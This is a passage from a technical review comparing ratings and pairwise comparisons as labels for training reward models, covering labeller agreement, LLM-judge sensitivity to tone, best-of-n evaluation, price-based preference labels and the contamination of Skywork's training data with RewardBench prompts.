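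The evaluation format even affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one critic on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison critic raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating critic by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were practically the same, at 4.3 points for the comparison critic and 5.0 for the rating critic.

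### Ratings and comparisons from the same people

In the study by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, each labeller rated both answers and then compared them in the same task. Someone who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to say that the second is better. The correlation of 0.90 therefore mainly shows that people don't contradict themselves within a few minutes. Bansal and colleagues tested whether one group's ratings predict another group's choices, which is a harder test.

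The team also averaged several labels for each pair and removed the pairs with the widest disagreement before calculating the correlation. A correlation also barely falls when two answers have equal ratings but labellers slightly prefer one, whereas Bansal and colleagues count this as a full disagreement.

In a rough comparison using the published percentages, about 20% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were tied in one format but not the other, less than half the 45.0% in the table. Stronger preferences also went with larger differences in ratings. Labellers' ratings differed by one point in 58.0% of the pairs with a slight preference, and by three or four points in 93.4% of those with a strong one.

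### How filtering raises agreement

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement between labellers with the same weighted kappa as in HelpSteer2, which has this formula:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items to which one labeller gave label $i$ and another gave label $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if both labelled at random but used each label as often as they really did. A disagreement of three places on the scale counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one place. For the table above, with "equal" as the middle of the scale, kappa is about 0.2.

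Filtering the HelpSteer2 comparisons raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. Keeping only the three closest votes on each pair, and dropping pairs where even those votes were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping near-ties, pairs whose average vote rounded to zero, added the rest.

Much of this rise follows from the method. Suppose five labellers each toss a coin, without reading the answers, to decide which one is "slightly better". At least three of the coins must land the same way, so the three closest votes are always unanimous. Kappa for those votes is 1, although the labels contain no information. With only three labellers there are no votes to discard, but dropping the pairs on which they disagree has a similar effect.

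Removing near-ties raises kappa because it takes out pairs on which labellers chose different sides and leaves a larger share of the labels near the ends of the scale, where random labelling would produce larger disagreements. The filters may still improve the training data, because they remove mistaken clicks and careless votes. But the kappa of 0.878 covers only the pairs left after filtering, so it overestimates how well two new labellers would agree.

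Before filtering, HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings had a reliability of 0.465, and comparisons were only 0.02 higher. This difference means very little because the two scales have different numbers of labels.

Choosing the closest votes also affects the finding that labellers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons detect differences too small for the rating scale, and they probably do detect some. But labellers could not call a tie. If they chose at random between two equally good answers, this method would report a preference 25% of the time with three votes, 62.5% with four and 100% with five. Each pair had three to five labellers, so chance could account for much of the 45.5%.

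### Reliability when the same experts use both formats

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability more directly, though with paintings instead of answers. Fifteen experts rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brushwork. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings. Five experts covered each of three kinds of painting, and the researchers measured how closely each expert's ranking matched their group's.

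This correlation ranged across experts from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they could look at reference paintings for each grade. One expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of ratings that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

Comparisons did better partly because there were more of them. Each expert made 250 ratings and 3,060 comparisons, and more judgements average out more noise. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted the ratings into verdicts on the same pairs and measured agreement on single verdicts. Comparisons still did better, with a kappa (in a version for several labellers) of 0.373 against 0.306 for ratings, though neither figure is high. The experts had already studied every painting once before they began comparing, which may have helped.

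The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7. Judging a pair took about as long as rating a painting, so the extra time came from the number of pairs. A developer with a fixed budget might get a more reliable ranking by paying more people to rate than by paying a few to compare, but the study didn't test this.

Ratings can also be very reliable with suitable material. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated answers from language models, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967.

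### LLM judges are steadier when they rate

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that LLM judges' ratings were harder to manipulate than their comparisons. They took pairs of chatbot answers and recorded which one each of four open language models preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, under instructions not to change the facts. The rewrites changed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores from 1 to 7.

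Lower sensitivity is unlikely to fully explain why scores change less. In another of their experiments, the researchers told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed three formatting instructions, which a program could check. Two large judges could usually tell an answer that followed all three from one that didn't, whether they scored answers or compared them in pairs. When the worse answer sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of the scores hardly changed.

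When both answers followed every instruction, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing the answers directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option. A judge that has to look for a difference between two equally good answers may choose based on tone.

This result may not apply directly to people, because Tripathi and colleagues tested no human labellers. The main weakness of human ratings is that different people use the scale differently, and a single LLM judge that scores every answer doesn't have this problem. Rating also doesn't protect people from the influence of a confident tone. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed more factual mistakes in confident answers even though they were not making comparisons.

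People's comparisons also don't seem to add much bias towards one position. In the HelpSteer2 data, labellers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Their ratings favoured the second by about the same amount, 39.3% to 33.9%, so the second answers may have been better. So the evidence for choosing ratings to avoid distraction is much stronger for a team that uses LLM judges than for one that hires people.

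### Whether people would give the same label again

Labellers may not have a settled preference to report in either format. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common, especially for questions about values. Survey research has long shown that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists reported in 1971 that people may choose one option but give a higher number to the one they rejected. Some mismatch between ratings and comparisons may therefore remain however carefully people label.

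Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attribute 25 of the 44 cases to labellers who had no real preference. This proportion doesn't show how many labels overall are meaningless, because it covers only cases in which the ratings changed.

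They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts said the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Removing the least consistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of labellers gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent labels for prompts are biased towards "harmless". Another possible explanation is that someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say nobody yet knows whether removing or downweighting inconsistent labellers would produce a better critic.

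People's comparisons can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance, but it led the team to test its critic only on the stronger preferences.

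If ties are ignored and the changes are random, even a perfect critic would match only 68% to 80% of these people's choices, by the same reasoning that gave 73% to 84% for the InstructGPT labellers. Asking the person who wrote the question avoids misreading what the user wanted, but it doesn't make that person's choices repeatable.

Averages can be stable even when individual votes aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), on advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human comparisons into random halves and estimated people's overall preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't, where 1 is perfect. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to know which kind of answer people prefer on average, but less so for one whose test set has a single vote per pair. There, a critic can lose a point because the voter would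 have chosen differently on another day.

Repeating questions won't reveal whether a person judges by the same standard as other people or the developer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between people on overall similarity was only 0.373, where 1 is perfect. Each person may have been applying a steady standard of their own. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that the same can happen with usefulness, because a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency test even if the developer meant something else.

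## Which kind of label trains the better critic

The cleanest way to compare ratings with comparisons is to keep the prompts and answers the same and change only the labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did this in 2024 with the HelpSteer2 answers. They collected preferences directly from labellers instead of inferring them from ratings. They also wanted labels with little noise, and point to a 7-billion-parameter model that scored below 55% on RewardBench's hard chat pairs after training on HH-RLHF. That is barely better than guessing, so a difference between label formats can't show up in a result like that.

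Every critic in the experiment started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The scaled Bradley-Terry loss weights a strong preference up to three times as much as a slight one.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
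| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

With the plain loss, the comparison critic scored 1.5 points lower overall than the regression critic. It did worse on hard chat and safety but 2.1 points better on reasoning. The scaled loss cut the overall gap to 0.3 points.

A gap of 0.3 points is too small to show a real difference. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of pairs alone. Each score is also the best of up to twelve, because the team tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of the critic for each, and reported the one that scored highest on RewardBench itself. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if training uses everything the labellers recorded, including preference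 strength. That seems a fair reading for a model of this size.

### Training on ratings and then on comparisons

The best critics used both kinds of label. Training the regression critic further on comparisons, with the scaled loss, raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7. Extra training alone doesn't explain the increase, because the critic scored 92.9 when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues repeated this second stage with preferences worked out from the original ratings. The stated comparisons therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack, perhaps about pairs of answers with equal ratings.

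The gain also depended on how training used preference strength. From the same starting point, training with the plain loss gave 92.7 and with the margin loss 93.0, so neither improved on the regression critic. The 0.7-point gain is modest evidence for combining the labels, especially since the team chose versions by their RewardBench scores. Extrapolating beyond the trained weights raised the score to 94.1, but the team tried 28 extrapolation factors, and picking the best one could account for the last 0.4 points.

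The order of the two stages matters. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave 92.2, worse than training on ratings alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues blame the range of Bradley-Terry scores, which can extend far beyond the rating scale. If a critic scores an answer −15 and the answer's rating is 3, the squared error is 324. A new last layer with an output near 0 would have an error of about 9.

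Labellers had also written a few sentences explaining each preference, so the team tested explanations as another kind of label. They trained language models to read both answers and write which was better. Critics trained to write full explanations scored 88.1, while those trained to write only the number of the better answer scored 90.0. Training on explanations made the critic worse, though a few thousand free-form comments may be too few to learn from.

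Some developers already have ratings and want to turn them into comparisons. An experiment on policies suggests that this is a poor substitute for asking people. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate critic, by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The team measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares a policy's answers with a reference model's:

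| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on stated comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO on preferences worked out from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |

The converted ratings made the policy worse on both tests, and even the stated comparisons improved it on only one. These results are therefore stronger evidence against converting ratings than for this way of training.

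### How closely the data matched

In the 70-billion-parameter experiment, the regression and Bradley-Terry critics drew on the same prompts and answers, but the regression critic got more training. It learned from about 20,000 rated answers, two for each of roughly 10,000 prompts. For the comparisons used to train the Bradley-Terry critic, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues dropped ties and disputed pairs, which left 6,766 pairs. They trained on the ratings twice but on the comparisons only once, because a second pass made the Bradley-Terry critics overfit. The regression critic therefore processed about 40,000 answers and the Bradley-Terry critic about 13,500. This fits their reported computing times of 24 hours for regression and 8 hours for Bradley-Terry on an eight-processor machine.

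It is hard to say whether this favours regression or comparisons. The regression critic had more examples, but the missing pairs might not have helped the comparison critic. When the team put the disputed pairs back, the score of their best two-stage critic fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Comparisons are arguably the more efficient label in computing time, since the scaled loss came within 0.3 points of regression after a third of the processing. They don't save money on labelling, because the developer still has to pay the people who labelled the dropped pairs.

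The same two data sets gave a very different result with smaller models. Ahrabian and colleagues took 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, trained each one with both methods, and tested the critics on RewardBench. Regression did better for 37 of the 40 models, by an average of 13.1 points over the whole pool. The averages for their three size groups are:

| Parameters | Models | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Gap |
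|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 16.9 |
| Over 6 billion | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.3 |

In Ahrabian and colleagues' scores, the gap between regression and Bradley-Terry is about three times as large for models above 3 billion parameters as for those below. Gemma-2-9b, one of the two strong models they name, scored 88.1 with regression and 72.3 with Bradley-Terry, a gap of 15.8 points. These scores don't support their claim that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, or their suggestion that it could close at around 70 billion parameters.

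Many of the Bradley-Terry scores look like the result of failed training. On ordinary chat pairs, the easiest category, all but one of the regression critics scored above 89%. The Bradley-Terry critic built on Falcon3-7B scored 50.6%, about the same as guessing, while the plain Bradley-Terry critic with 70 billion parameters had scored 97.5%. Bad test labels are probably not the cause. Ahrabian and colleagues had PhD students recheck 50 of the pairs that the best critics most often got wrong, and the students' majority verdict agreed with the benchmark 98% of the time.

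Several features of the experiment may have contributed to this result. With batches of 64, the model gets about 106 updates from one pass over the comparisons and about 630 from two passes over the ratings. Ahrabian and colleagues also used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores how strong each preference was. And the regression critics benefited somewhat from comparisons, because the team combined the regression critics' five outputs using the weights that best ranked a validation set of compared pairs.

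The number of updates can't fully explain the difference, because regression also had about six times as many in the 70-billion-parameter experiment, where the two methods nearly tied. A smaller model may need more updates before its new last layer becomes useful. Ahrabian and colleagues also saw much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry, and recommend regression where possible. That is good advice for a developer with a model of this size and about 10,000 labelled prompts. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how the same models would perform with ten times as many comparisons.

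The starting model can matter as much as the labels. Among the models with more than 6 billion parameters, regression critics trained on the same ratings scored from 72.2 to 88.1.

### Order within a prompt and level across prompts

Both experiments measured pairwise accuracy, which can't detect the main advantage claimed for ratings, that a score means the same thing for every prompt. Suppose two prompts have two answers each, and two critics score all four:

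| Answer | Average rating | Critic 1 | Critic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better answer | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Prompt 1, worse answer | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Prompt 2, better answer | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2, worse answer | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

Critic 1 has a pairwise accuracy of 100%, but its correlation with the ratings is −0.84. A developer who kept every answer that critic 1 scored above 3 would keep the two bad answers and throw away the two good ones. Critic 2 has a correlation of 0.95 and would filter the answers perfectly, but in best-of-n it could only pick at random. Critic 1 would rank far above critic 2 on RewardBench.

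Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that among the RewardBench answers their best Bradley-Terry critic scored at about −15, preferred and rejected answers were equally common. This is weak evidence about the critic's scale. Almost any critic has a score like that, because whether an answer wins depends on its opponent. A proper test would compare scores from both kinds of critic with fresh ratings across many prompts.

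The failure of critic 2 occurs in practice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with a set of reference scores, a level many teams would accept. When GPT-5 chose the best of the four answers to a prompt, it picked the one with the highest reference score 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

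Landesberg also measured recovery, which compares the average reference score $\bar{O}$ of the judge's choices with those of random and perfect choices:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\bar{O}_{\text{judge}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{O}_{\text{perfect}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}$$

The judge's recovery was 21.0%, so best-of-4 gave only about a fifth of the improvement that was available.

The two results fit together because a correlation across all answers mixes two things. If $B$ is the share of a score's variance that comes from differences between the prompts' averages, and $W$ is the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, then:

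$$r = \sqrt{B_S B_O}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{W_S W_O}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

The subscript $S$ stands for the judge's scores and $O$ for the reference scores. In Landesberg's data, $B$ was 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference, and the correlation within prompts was 0.27. The second term is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good answers overall, which doesn't help anyone choose between four answers to one prompt.

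GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs it had to separate, which made the choice harder. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't solve this. When Landesberg recalibrated several judges' scores this way, the overall correlation rose by 23% on average, but the choices were no better.

Easy test cases can hide the problem. Landesberg also had one deliberately bad answer for each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the other four answers, which were similar to each other. A developer who plans to use best-of-n should test a critic on answers that are about as similar as the policy's own drafts.

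Asking the judge to compare answers directly had mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In a stricter best-of-4 test, where the judge compared every pair of answers, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately. Some judges were good at both tasks. GPT-5.2, for example, had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and a recovery of 69.4%.

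The study tested prompted judges rather than trained critics, and its reference scores are only estimates of quality. A regression critic would also have far fewer ties. The study is therefore evidence about how to test a critic, not evidence against training one on ratings.

### Why comparisons can favour the wrong model

Pairwise comparisons are also limited because they record a trivial improvement and a vital one in the same way, as one win, however accurate the labels are. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method can always choose the best available model from such data.

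In their example, two models differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100. Model B gives slightly better answers to the other two, each an improvement worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6.

The proof turns this into a case where no method can succeed using comparisons alone. Two people agree on every comparison, but one values the medical correction at 100. The other is testing a model for writing fiction and values it at 0.3, so B is better for that person, by 0.4 to 0.3. Because both people produce the same data, a method that uses only comparisons must choose the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two people would agree on those as well.

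The theorem rules out a method that is always right, but one that is usually right may be good enough. The theorem also matters only when a developer has to give up quality on some prompts to gain it on others, which does seem to happen in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended up higher than at the start.

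The proof also covers only comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. A labeller could instead say whether they would rather have the better medical answer or the better answers to both other prompts. That comparison would distinguish the two people in the example. Whitfill and Slocum mention that future work could try choices between lotteries, a standard way for economists to measure strength of preference.

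Bradley-Terry scores don't solve the problem because the gap between two scores measures how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much more useful they find it. Whitfill and Slocum point out that correcting a typo, as in the earlier example, could then count for as much as correcting a medical error.

A second result in the paper shows what a score needs in order to choose between models. Two scores $r$ and $r'$ rank all possible models the same way exactly when there is a positive number $a$ and an offset $b(x)$ for each prompt such that:

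$$r'(x, y) = a\, r(x, y) + b(x)$$

The offset can differ for every prompt, so it doesn't matter here that Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point. But $a$ has to be the same for every prompt, so a gap of 1 must represent the same difference in usefulness on a medical question as on a limerick. The theorem therefore shows that critics need a common unit for differences, but it doesn't support the argument that they need absolute ratings.

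Ordinary ratings don't provide that unit. Whitfill and Slocum point out that 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as 1 out of 5. The range is also too small. On HelpSteer2's 0-to-4 scale, the largest gap is four times the smallest, while the example needs a ratio of 500 to 1. Labellers also rate an answer against what its prompt asked for, so perfect advice about a drug dose and a perfect limerick both get a 4. The three levels of preference strength in the HelpSteer2 comparisons have similar limits. Either kind of label is better for this purpose than one that only records which answer won, but neither meets the theorem's requirement.

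### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum used money as the common unit, asking labellers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five people. The answers came from HH-RLHF and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The labellers said that naming a price took only 6% to 10% longer than picking the better answer.

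The researchers divided each person's prices by that person's standard deviation, so that labellers who spent freely wouldn't count for more than those who spent carefully. In one example, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message, and the price of a proper answer was 6.34 standard deviations. In another, both answers explained "nuclear family" adequately, and the price of the fuller one was 0.13.

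If $w_i$ is the price of moving from answer $y_i$ to answer $y_i'$, training minimises the squared difference between the price and the gap in scores:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i') - r_\theta(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

An improvement with a price of 5 should then have a gap five times as large as one with a price of 1. This resembles the margin squared error that did poorly in the Skywork experiment, but that loss used the same target for every pair, whereas here the labeller sets it.

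Whitfill and Slocum tested the prices by training policies with a version of DPO that uses this loss. A DPO policy can also serve as a critic. Its score for an answer is $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the answer under the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before training, and $\beta$ controls how far training may move the policy from its starting point.

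On pairs held out of training, scores from price training predicted the prices with a 55.92% lower mean squared error than scores from ordinary DPO did. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the prices contain real information, because they would expect both methods to have similar errors if the prices were only noise.

That reasoning doesn't hold, because only one of the methods had learned to predict prices. Suppose the prices were noise, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A model trained on them with squared error would learn to predict 0 every time, and its error would be 1. Predictions with the same average and variance as the prices but uncorrelated with them would have an error of 2. Training on prices would therefore halve the error without teaching the model anything about the answers. It would be fairer to compare how well each method's gaps correlate with the prices,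 since correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution isn't logistic. But the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the errors people make when they judge a given pair. The true gaps can vary from pair to pair in any way.

The downstream experiments are more informative. In the most direct one, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred as a whole. Training on a labeller's prices led to a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, while training on comparisons did so in 83.3%. The two methods chose different models in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the labeller had no preference in 12 of these, and that prices led to the model the labeller preferred in 32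 of the other 36.

So the problem in the theorem occurs with real people, although comparisons alone gave an acceptable answer five times out of six. The advantage of prices may be smaller than it looks, because the same labellers supplied the prices and judged the models, and because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of this experiment before expanding one with promising results.

A simulation used an existing critic's scores in place of true usefulness. Training on the exact gaps between scores produced a policy with a 50% higher average score than training on the winners alone. After 2,000 steps, it scored higher than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. The simulated labels had none of the mistakes real labellers make, so the result shows how much labelling the strength of a preference could help under ideal conditions.

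With real prices and a 7-billion-parameter model, the results were much weaker:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer scored higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As Whitfill and Slocum predicted, price training did better on substance and worse on style, but neither method ranked answers much better than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum report almost 55% more wins on Arena-Hard, but on 500 prompts that is roughly 30 wins against 19, which could be chance. The setting of $\beta$ mattered much more than the choice of method. With a smaller $\beta$, price training ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and ordinary DPO ranked 50.0% correctly. With a larger $\beta$, both ranked only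 34.0% correctly.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also had discouraging results with simpler strength labels. Labels with three levels of strength had improved their critics, but made no visible difference to 70-billion-parameter policies trained directly on the pairs. These policies scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard with plain DPO, 52.6 with margin DPO and 52.9 with scaled DPO.

Nobody in the pricing study paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that found stated and real payments are not very different. Exaggeration would matter only if it were uneven, because a common factor doesn't change which model comes out best. Uneven exaggeration seems likely when a labeller prices medical advice that somebody else will follow. Some labellers gave values as multiples of a reference improvement instead of in money, and the data set mixes the two. On a small set of shared pairs, labellers agreed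 only about 67% of the time.

### Choosing labels for a particular job

The choice depends mainly on what the scores are for, because each use needs something different from them:

| Use | What the scores must get right | Best choice of label |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Order of answers to one prompt | Comparisons with preference strength, ideally after training on ratings |
| Filtering with a fixed threshold | Level across prompts | Ratings |
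| Reinforcement learning | Order, and the size of gaps | Comparisons with preference strength, ideally after training on ratings |
| Choosing between models that are good at different things | Size of gaps in a common unit | Prices or another measure of stakes |

The only support for comparisons in the first and third rows is a lead of 0.7 points on one benchmark, for a 70-billion-parameter model that had already learned from ratings. A team that can collect only one kind of label loses little by choosing ratings, and they are probably the better choice for a model under about 10 billion parameters with a data set of this size. Comparisons make more sense as the only label when the team can't get raters to use a scale consistently, or when most answers are good enough to get the top grade.

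Prices are worth trying when mistakes on some prompts matter far more than mistakes on others, as in a product that answers both medical and casual questions. A cheaper alternative is for the developer to decide how much each kind of prompt matters and weight the training pairs accordingly. These weights don't capture differences between individual answers, but they don't depend on labellers guessing what a stranger's problem is worth.

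Teams can often collect both ratings and comparisons. Most of a labeller's work is reading the two answers, and someone who has read both can rate each one and then say which is better and by how much, as the HelpSteer2 labellers did. The developer can train a regression critic on the ratings, save a copy for filtering, and continue training another copy on the comparisons. The saved copy is important because the second stage no longer keeps scores between 0 and 4, which makes a threshold of 3 meaningless.

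## Test prompts found in critic training data

Many of the comparisons between critics so far rely on differences of a point or less on RewardBench. Such small differences are hard to trust if the critics were trained on prompts from the test, and in 2024 it emerged that several leading critics had been.

The Skywork critics are the best-documented case. In October 2024, the 27-billion-parameter critic from the comparison of losses ranked first on RewardBench's public leaderboard, and an 8-billion-parameter version ranked seventh. Liu and colleagues had trained both on 81,973 pairs selected from seven public data sets.

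About a third of those pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a set in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the prompts and the answers. The Magpie method gives a chat model an empty conversation that stops where the user's message should begin. Because the model has learned to continue conversations, it writes a message that a user might send. An existing critic, ArmoRM, scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones became the preferred and rejected answers.

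While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, RewardBench's maintainers told them that about 5,000 of the Magpie Ultra prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Nathan Lambert published the search for overlapping prompts under the username natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. He thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of these prompts, and that the model reproduced them when prompted to generate new ones.

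Lambert points out that some of RewardBench's prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca. The same public prompt could have reached the benchmark and Skywork's data separately, without anybody copying the test, so the overlap doesn't mean that Meta trained on RewardBench itself.

### How the n-gram search works

Lambert's script searches for n-gram matches by listing every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words in each prompt. It then counts the runs that each training prompt shares with each RewardBench prompt, and flags the training prompt if it shares any. The threshold is effectively seven words, because any longer shared run contains a shared run of seven. The longer runs affect only the score that ranks the matches.

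If two prompts share one unbroken run of $L$ words, with $L$ at least 12 and no repetition inside the run, the score is:

$$\sum_{n=7}^{13} (L - n + 1) = 7L - 63$$

Lambert prints three example matches, with scores of 2,128, 350 and 294. Shared runs of 313, 59 and 51 words would produce these scores, so the examples look like copies of whole passages. A score of 1 means that the prompts share only seven consecutive words.

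The script splits text with a standard tool whose default settings ignore capitalization, punctuation and one-character words. It therefore treats two arithmetic problems as identical if they differ only in their single-digit numbers.

Liu and colleagues ran the script on their own data and on two other widely used sets of preferences:

| Training data | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
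|---|---|---|
| Skywork, before cleaning | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, after cleaning | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra only. This took out 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by less than a third. They describe the remaining matches as scattered among the other sources and probably benign.

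The counts of test prompts may be too high. The published script searches each source separately and adds up the results, so it counts a RewardBench prompt twice if it matches two sources. Of the 673 matches, 233 were in a set of maths problems and 297 in programming problems. RewardBench includes the same programming problems in six languages, with 44 to 53 matches in each, so the 297 are probably a few dozen problems counted several times.

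Each matched test prompt also matched at least eight training prompts on average. Llama may have produced the same prompt repeatedly, but stock phrases would create the same pattern. "What is the smallest positive integer such that" is eight words long and could open hundreds of unrelated problems. The 5,402 matches may well include many prompts that share only a phrase like this with a test prompt.

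### Why the scores rose after cleaning

Liu and colleagues retrained both critics on the cleaned data, expecting that real contamination would have inflated the original scores. Both critics scored higher than before:

| Critic | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, original data | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8 billion, cleaned data | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
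| 27 billion, original data | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27 billion, cleaned data | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

The reasoning column is the most informative because it covers the maths and programming problems, which account for 79% of the matches. A critic that had memorised test items should have lost most there, but both critics improved. The team also removed every remaining match from the other sources, and the results hardly changed.

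Preference 700K matched more RewardBench prompts than Skywork's data did, but the same two language models scored only 86.9 and 88.1 after training on it. This is further evidence that other differences between the data sets mattered far more than any advantage from the overlap.

The retraining changed several things at once, so these results don't show that the overlap was harmless. The new critics had about 5,000 fewer pairs to learn from. The team also used a small validation set to decide when to stop training them, which it doesn't mention doing for the original critics. The gains of 0.6 and 0.5 points are small enough to be luck if each version was trained only once.

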